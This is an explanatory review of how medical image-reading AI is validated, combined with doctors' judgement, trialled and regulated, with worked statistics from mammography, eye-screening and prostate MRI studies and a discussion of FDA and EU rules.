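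Software can also compare an image's features with those of the training images and flag the image if none are close. This should catch the skull, but it may miss a subtler change, such as a new scanner, if the network's features don't reflect it.

### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of diagnoses, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any trained network. Suppose a developer has 99 patients with known diagnoses, none used in training, and wants the set to miss the right diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

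For each of the 99, the developer calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. The cut-off is the 90th smallest error score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the cut-off is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis for a new patient that has an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, heart failure 0.30, COPD 0.10 and all other diagnoses combined 0.05, it lists pneumonia and heart failure.

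The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient resembles the other 99, the error score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is in the set:

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate, 10% in this example. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but a poor network needs larger sets to meet it.

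The 90% is an average over patients and over the calibration cases a developer might collect. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the result for many patients. When they calibrated a model for colon tissue with ten images, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) was below 85% for 19% of the calibration sets. With 200 images the problem disappeared. With the 99 cases above, a developer would have about a 6% chance of coverage below 85%.

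Overall coverage, like overall accuracy, can hide poor results for one group. In Mehrtens and colleagues' test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but the sets contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than required for harmless moles. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but they need enough cases from every group.

The same problem can affect difficult images. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a popular variant designed to keep sets small. The variant met its overall target on 17,778 CT images, but it listed more than one answer for only ten of them and too often left out the right answer for ambiguous images.

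The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a tumour detector on tissue from three clinics, and it missed its coverage target on tissue from two others. It also missed the target when only the proportion of tumours changed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, so each hospital would need its own labelled cases.

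Even a valid set may not be useful. If the only options are cancer and no cancer, a set that contains both gives the doctor no information. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage levels contained both. Sets are more helpful when there are several possible diagnoses. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers, the set included the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. One of its sets showed that a breast tumour's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was uncertain and needed another laboratory test.

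It is less clear what a doctor should do with a set. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure doesn't show which is more likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way to use such a set is not well defined. A patient can get the wrong care even when the set contains the right diagnosis. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, addressed this by penalising harmful actions, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. On a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the share of patients with abnormal lungs for whom the system recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. In exchange, it recommended more caution than necessary for other patients.

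Li and Yu also had their software withhold claims that the data could not support. The software made no harmful errors on 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. But after allowing for the many rules they had tested, they could not rule out a true error rate as high as 21.6%.

### Letting the AI answer only when it is reliable

Selective referral uses confidence scores to leave the AI the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to a doctor. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system, CoDoC. The journal version appeared in 2023.

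CoDoC needs only the AI's score, so it can work with a commercial product that the hospital can't inspect or change. Developers train it on past cases for which they have the score, the doctor's decision and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the doctor does better. It refers a patient to the doctor if the patient's score falls in a range where the doctor does better.

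Suppose 1,000 women have scores in a range that the AI would clear, and five of them have cancer. Radiologists found four of the cancers but also recalled 60 healthy women. Leaving this range to the AI would miss those four cancers but avoid the 60 false alarms, so the decision depends on how the developers weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Few cancers fall in any narrow range, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

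The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC referred uncertain cases to that same process:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
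| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The setting that found more cancers also raised about ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse because they allowed a difference of up to five percentage points, a generous margin for a screening programme.

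Referral can improve results only if doctors are right in cases that the AI gets wrong and the score helps to identify those cases. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial tuberculosis tools but didn't help the other two, which were the most accurate. The researchers then trained a more flexible version on the test cases, which should have given it an unfair advantage, and still found almost no improvement.

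All these results come from simulations that used decisions doctors had already made. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, called the settings "hypothetical". Radiologists who received only the referred cases would see more cancers and fewer easy mammograms, which might change how they read them.

Verboom and colleagues (2025) based referral on the AI's uncertainty alone, without estimating how well radiologists would do. Their AI cleared or recalled a woman only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. The data were 41,469 Dutch mammograms, which included 332 cancers found at screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the mammograms, with cancer detection and recalls similar to those of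 ordinary double reading. Healthcare in Europe reports that the strategy would have missed one of the cancers found at screening. This was also a simulation on past cases. One of the researchers told RSNA that some women might eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but that "we're not there yet".

### When the doctor is the uncertain one

Doctors can also refer cases they are unsure about to the AI. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists each read 300 mammography examinations and marked those they were unsure about. The researchers tested several ways of combining the radiologists' readings with the AI's, including letting the AI decide the uncertain cases. The AUC rose from 0.83 without AI to 0.88 when they used the more serious of the two assessments. But they left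 out examinations that experts had rated "probably benign", which are some of the hardest to judge, and a fifth of the remaining examinations showed cancer.

This approach depends on doctors recognising when they might be wrong, and AI can make that harder. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, students, general dentists and dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay with and without AI. AI made them more confident in both their right and their wrong answers. Students' and general dentists' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, while radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trainees who saw AI results for mammograms changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but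 their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may have come from looking a second time.

Showing doctors how reliable each AI result is might counter this effect. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a system that does this for mammograms, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, clearing everyone would be correct 99% of the time, so the test almost certainly included a much higher proportion of cancers than screening does. These figures also measure only the system's accuracy. Showing that it reduces automation bias would require measuring how often radiologists reject its wrong results.

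## Testing in new hospitals, in trials and after approval

Most of the results described so far come from stored images, or from experiments in which no patient's care depended on the answer. A hospital that is thinking of buying a model wants to know what will happen when its own staff use it on its own patients. Several kinds of evidence bear on that:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
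|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Whether the model works on new patients from the same source | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Whether it works on another institution's patients | What doctors do with its results |
| Reader study | How AI changes doctors' answers on a fixed set of cases | Whether they act the same way at work, where disease is rarer and mistakes matter |
| Prospective study | How the model, and sometimes the staff, perform on patients as they arrive | Whether the AI caused any difference between groups |
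| Randomised trial | Whether using the AI changed the outcome measured | Whether another product or country would give the same result |
| Monitoring | Whether the model still works at this hospital | What would have happened without it |

Monitoring is last because of when it happens. It isn't stronger evidence than a trial.

### Validation at another hospital

In external validation, researchers fix the model and its threshold before they run it on another hospital's patients. If they change the threshold after seeing the results, they have used that hospital's images to develop the model and can no longer use them to test it. They should include patients in the order they arrived, because a hand-picked set may have too many clear cases.

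*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model called PI-CAI-2B, which researchers trained on 18,471 prostate MRI scans and tested on three outside groups. Its AUC was 0.86 for 476 men with suspected cancer. For two groups from screening studies, it was 0.89 (1,108 men) and 0.84 (390 men). These figures might lead a hospital to expect the model to do about equally well anywhere.

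The researchers also compared the model with radiologists at a threshold chosen for high specificity. In the larger screening group, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers but would have more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller group, it found a similar number of cancers and would have avoided over 19% of unnecessary biopsies. Some of this difference may come from the radiologists, because any model's false alarms look worse when compared with a team that recommends few biopsies. The groups were also small. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a published threshold will have the same effect on its own patients.

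Stored images also can't always show whether AI was right to flag a mammogram. If radiologists cleared it years ago, the woman had no biopsy at the time, so researchers can't tell an early cancer from a false alarm unless a cancer appeared later. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 stored examinations from Norway. Using AI to choose which examinations radiologists read could have cut the number of readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Two radiologists normally read each examination there, so cutting more than half of the readings would have left some women's images with no human reader, which is hard to justify on stored images alone.

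### Silent tests on new patients

A hospital can run a model on new patients' images as they come in, without showing anyone the results. This tests the model on current scanners and patients without putting the patients' care at risk.

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports a test of Aidoc's aneurysm detector on 3,856 CT scans at Northwell Health, a US hospital system. The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6%, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists, and found 55 aneurysms that they had not reported. But only 78.2% of its positive results were correct, compared with 92.7% of theirs.

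These percentages imply that the radiologists found about 140 aneurysms and the AI about 165, including all but 30 of theirs. The AI also raised about 46 false alarms, which radiologists using it would have had to tell apart from the 55 or so aneurysms they had missed. A silent test can't show how well they would do that. The figures also imply that the total included only aneurysms that the AI or the radiologists had found. Any that both missed were left out, so both sensitivities are probably too high.

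A silent test can also expose a problem that external validation missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted later cancers. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the radiologists' 95.2%. When the researchers then ran the software silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and concluded that the threshold needed resetting.

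### Eye screening in the United States and Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. The researchers compared IDx-DR's diagnoses with those a specialist reading centre made from more detailed images.

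Among the 819 people in the main analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% beforehand, so they could not pick easier ones after seeing the results. The system produced a result for 96.1% of patients. These results are strong evidence that ordinary clinics could use the system accurately. However, the trial had no comparison group and did not measure whether using the system prevented vision loss.

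Google's eye-screening tool had also done well on stored photographs before Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The tool rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Dim surroundings help the pupil open, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Rejecting poor images protects accuracy, but patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some patients worried about the journey. Uploading images was slow, and when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened 100 people instead of the usual 200.

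The 21% counts single images, whereas the American trial's 3.9% counts patients after repeated attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, testing accuracy on stored photographs would not have revealed the dark-room problem or the slow connections. The network itself may have been accurate. In a later prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists.

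### The German study of mammography

Researchers have since run much larger studies in breast screening. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), included 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Germany. For each examination, each radiologist could choose whether to use AI software from the company Vara.

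The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared a mammogram that the software had classified as highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the software.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
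|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. Before adjustment, it had more recalls, so the favourable recall result depends on the adjustment. The researchers had good reason to adjust because the groups differed from the start. The AI had rated 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other. They therefore compared women with the same AI rating and the same pair of radiologists.

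To check for remaining bias, the researchers applied the same analysis to a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could account for some of the gain. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Vara.

The safety net had a clearer effect, because the software recorded what happened after each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. They rejected the rest, and only follow-up can show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

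Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the AI had tagged "normal", or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. Nobody has tried this in the programme. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 on those the AI left unclassified. The tagged mammograms may have been easier to read, or the tag may have led radiologists to look less carefully.

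Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Some of these cases would never cause harm, and treating them exposes women to surgery for no benefit. A study that counts only cancers found at screening can't distinguish detecting more of these harmless cases from a real improvement.

### The Swedish randomised trial

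MASAI, a Swedish trial, dealt with both problems. It assigned women to groups at random, so radiologists' choices could not make the groups differ. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. A better screening programme should result in fewer of these cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that 105,934 women joined in 2021 and 2022. They excluded 19 of the women. For half the women, two radiologists read the mammogram without AI. For the others, AI software called Transpara first gave the mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then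 read mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers behind the interval rates, 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. It also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The largest possible reduction was 50%, which would have required giving every woman one reading instead of two.

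MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI was not much worse. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so AI passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers, though some headlines suggested it did. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of proving it.

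The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. Researchers can only count a cancer as missed if it later appears, so sensitivity here is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the rest of these extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found, in which case women gain earlier treatment, but some may never have caused harm.

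The European panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89). Later screening rounds will provide a better test, because the next round should find fewer dangerous cancers if AI is finding them earlier. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the lead researcher wants studies of future rounds and of cost. Gommers also told The ASCO Post that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one read every mammogram.

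MASAI tested one product at four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025) and collected no data on ethnicity, so it can't show whether the software works equally well for women of different backgrounds. It also tested triage and marked areas together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same triage would save no readings.

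### Other randomised trials

Even large trials can leave a modest effect uncertain for some time. Sánchez notes that in MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A hospital that compared a few thousand women before and after buying AI would find too few cancers to reliably detect a difference that small.

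Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, used AI to choose who should have an extra scan. Researchers offered a place to women with a clear mammogram whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned those who accepted to have an MRI scan or not. The MRI scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that had selected women by breast density. That comparison is between two separate trials, so it is not randomised. When these results were published in 2024, the trial had not yet reported its main outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months.

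Some trials find no benefit. In a South Korean emergency department, Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,576 patients with breathing problems or similar symptoms to have their chest X-ray read with or without AI. The doctors' sensitivity was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without it, and the false-alarm rates were also about the same. The software is now old, but a newer model with a higher AUC could also make no difference if doctors don't act on its correct results.

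ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that further randomised trials of AI in breast screening are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists. Few other uses of image-reading AI have nearly as much evidence.

### Reporting standards

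Doctors can judge a study only if its paper describes what the researchers did. Reviewers discarded most of the early COVID-19 studies because the papers left this out. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for reports of randomised trials. The new items cover which version of the software the researchers tested, how they selected images and handled unusable ones, what skills users needed, and how they analysed errors. STARD-AI, published in 2025, has 18 new or modified items for reports of diagnostic accuracy studies, covering the data, the model, its evaluation and its fairness.

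The item about unusable images, for example, matters because leaving them out can make a tool seem to detect more disease than it does. Suppose a tool detects 90% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 21% of images, the share rejected in the Thai clinics. If it rejects ill and healthy patients equally often, it detects the disease in only 71% of ill patients, but a paper that left out the rejected images would report 90%.

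A checklist makes gaps easier to spot, but it can't improve a badly designed study. A hospital can use the same list when it questions a company about a product.

### What approval in the United States requires

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation, partly on condition that the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis doesn't qualify. The American College of Radiology reports that FDA guidance from January 2026 kept this position. Adding an explanation to an image-reading model therefore doesn't exempt it from FDA regulation.

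The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised. The latest revision to the list shown in the agency's update log, *CDRH New* (2026), is dated September 4, 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counts 1,614 entries in that version, including 335 from 2025. About three quarters of the devices authorised in the first half of 2026 were for radiology. The total is approximate because, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list isn't comprehensive and staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

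Most devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Of the 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025, 1,376 took this route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The procedure involves performance tests, but the maker usually doesn't have to prove that patients do better.

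*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for better evidence on every device cleared by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had studies of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed trials whose records don't name the product. Some of the devices only sharpen images or measure organs, and it would make little sense to test whether those prevent deaths. Even so, three is very few for a list that includes hundreds of tools meant to find or diagnose disease.

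An earlier review in *JAMA Health Forum* examined the public summaries of 691 devices. IntuitionLabs reports that only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial. The review also found that 7.7% cited a prospective study and 95.5% gave no demographic information about the patients. The FDA warns that these summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so the agency's reviewers may have seen more. But a doctor usually can't tell from the summary whether a product was tested on patients like hers.

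Makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices (5.8%), mostly because of software faults. A recall can mean a correction instead of withdrawal from sale, so the recalled devices weren't necessarily useless. A low recall rate also isn't good evidence of accuracy, because users notice when a program crashes but can't tell when it misses 15% of cancers instead of 10%.

The FDA made a similar point in April 2026, when it refused a request from the developer Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe. The FDA answered that doctors may not learn a patient's true diagnosis until after a wrong result has done harm, and that in breast screening they often can't tell a correct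 flag from a false one without a biopsy.

The FDA also disclosed that over several years it had put on hold every submission in one category of detection or diagnosis software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had won clearance for similar products before. This is evidence that review catches weak testing, and a reason not to rely on a maker's reputation. The agency's log has a September 16 entry for another notice about exempting such software, so a hospital should ask whether a new product has been through review.

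### Duties after approval, in the US and the EU

The FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time, but developers often want to retrain a model. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree certain changes with the FDA in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. About 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had one, according to IntuitionLabs. A model with a plan may change without a new FDA review, so doctors need to know which version they are using. The plans carry labelling or notification requirements for this reason.

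US makers must also report harmful events, but the Congressional Research Service describes a debate about whether the FDA has enough power to monitor AI after it is sold. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs more. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring AI's real-world performance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

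Rules for models that write reports are less developed. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, it published a non-binding discussion paper that suggests assessing such models somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Before reaching patients, a model would go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation that it works as intended. The paper also describes ways to monitor models after sale, with more checks for riskier uses.

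In the European Union, image-reading software must meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation and continued monitoring after sale. Most such products also need approval from an independent body. The EU's AI Act adds duties that relate to clinicians' complaints. Makers will have to state a model's accuracy and known limits, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. They will also have to design it so that people can oversee it and help users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign trained staff to oversee the model and monitor how it works.

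The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, European doctors can't yet rely on the Act to obtain this information.

### Local testing and drift

The British mammography study and the prostate study both suggest that each hospital should test a model before using it. The hospital can run the model on its own recent scans, compare the results with biopsies or follow-up, and adjust the threshold if necessary. It can then run the model silently for a few weeks to check that images arrive correctly and that staff could handle the number of flags. A small hospital may not have enough patients with the disease to measure sensitivity precisely, but even a small test can reveal a badly wrong threshold or a scanner whose images the software can't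 read.

A model that passes testing may still get worse. Drift is a distribution shift that happens over time at the same hospital, perhaps because the hospital gets a new scanner, doctors refer different kinds of patients, or a new disease appears. Saha and colleagues, who tested the prostate model, warn in Hall's article that such shifts "may affect performance in ways that are not immediately apparent".

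Suppose a hospital runs a model on 3,000 X-rays a month and the model flags 10% of them. The monthly number of flags will usually vary between about 270 and 330 by chance alone. If it jumps to 400 after the hospital installs a new scanner, someone can investigate within weeks. Counting flags takes little work and doesn't require diagnoses, but it can't show whether accuracy has changed, because more flags might mean more false alarms or more ill patients.

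Checking accuracy directly takes much longer. If 30 of those patients have the disease and the model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, it will miss an average of six a month instead of three. But a model still at 90% would miss six or more in about one month in 14, so one bad month is only weak evidence of a drop. The hospital also has to find out which patients the model missed, which can take two years in breast screening.

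Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results in a registry. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which compares software results with radiologists' reports. If ten hospitals use the same version of a product, they collect ten times as many missed cases each month, and a drop in performance at only one hospital suggests a local cause. However, a report is a poor reference standard when the radiologist also missed the disease. If radiologists see the AI's result before writing their reports, agreement may show only that they followed it. A registry would have a more independent standard if hospitals regularly checked results against biopsies and later scans, and if radiologists read some images without AI.
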